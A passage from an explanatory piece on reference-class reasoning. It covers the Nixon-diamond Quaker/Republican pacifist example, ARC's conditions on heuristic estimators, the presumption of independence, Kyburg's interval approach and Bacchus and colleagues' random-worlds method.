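| Quaker only | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| Republican only | 380 | 60 | 80 |
| Neither | 520 | 60 | 40 |

In both populations, 20% of all people, 80% of Quakers and 20% of Republicans are pacifists. A Bayesian who knew a population's figures would give the same estimates in either one if she had learned at most one of the two facts about Dick. If she had learned both, she would estimate 100% in the first population and 0% in the second. Both sets of estimates satisfy the law of iterated expectations and the projection law, so these laws allow any answer.

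An estimator that meets ARC's conditions would still expect its estimate from both facts to be at least as good as its estimate from either one. This gives it a reason to combine the facts but no method for doing so. The presumption of independence provides a method. Suppose that being a Quaker is unrelated to being a Republican, both among pacifists and among everyone else. Republicans are as likely to be pacifists as the population as a whole, so learning that Dick is a Republican doesn't change the estimate of 80%. If half of the population were pacifists, and the rates for Quakers and Republicans were still 80% and 20%, the two facts would cancel out and the estimate would be 50%. The rate in the whole population therefore affects the answer even when we know the rates for two narrower classes.

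Some systems give no useful answer in such cases. If 15% of people with high cholesterol and 9% of heavy smokers develop heart disease, Kyburg's system only places the probability for a person in both groups between 0 and 1. Bacchus and colleagues consider this inappropriate, because people want degrees of belief so that they can act on incomplete evidence.

Bacchus and colleagues' own proposal, the random-worlds method, treats all possible worlds with a given number of individuals as equally likely. The probability of a claim is the share of worlds consistent with our knowledge in which the claim is true, in the limit as the number of individuals grows. They prove that under this method more specific information takes priority, irrelevant information has no effect, and penguins inherit the properties of birds other than flight. The method also combines evidence from conflicting classes when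 neither contains the other. None of this requires a separate rule of specificity, but it does require a prior that gives every world equal probability. The laws of conditional expectation hold for every prior, including those under which penguins fly. The preference for specific information therefore comes from the choice of prior, and nothing in ARC's two conditions corresponds to that choice.
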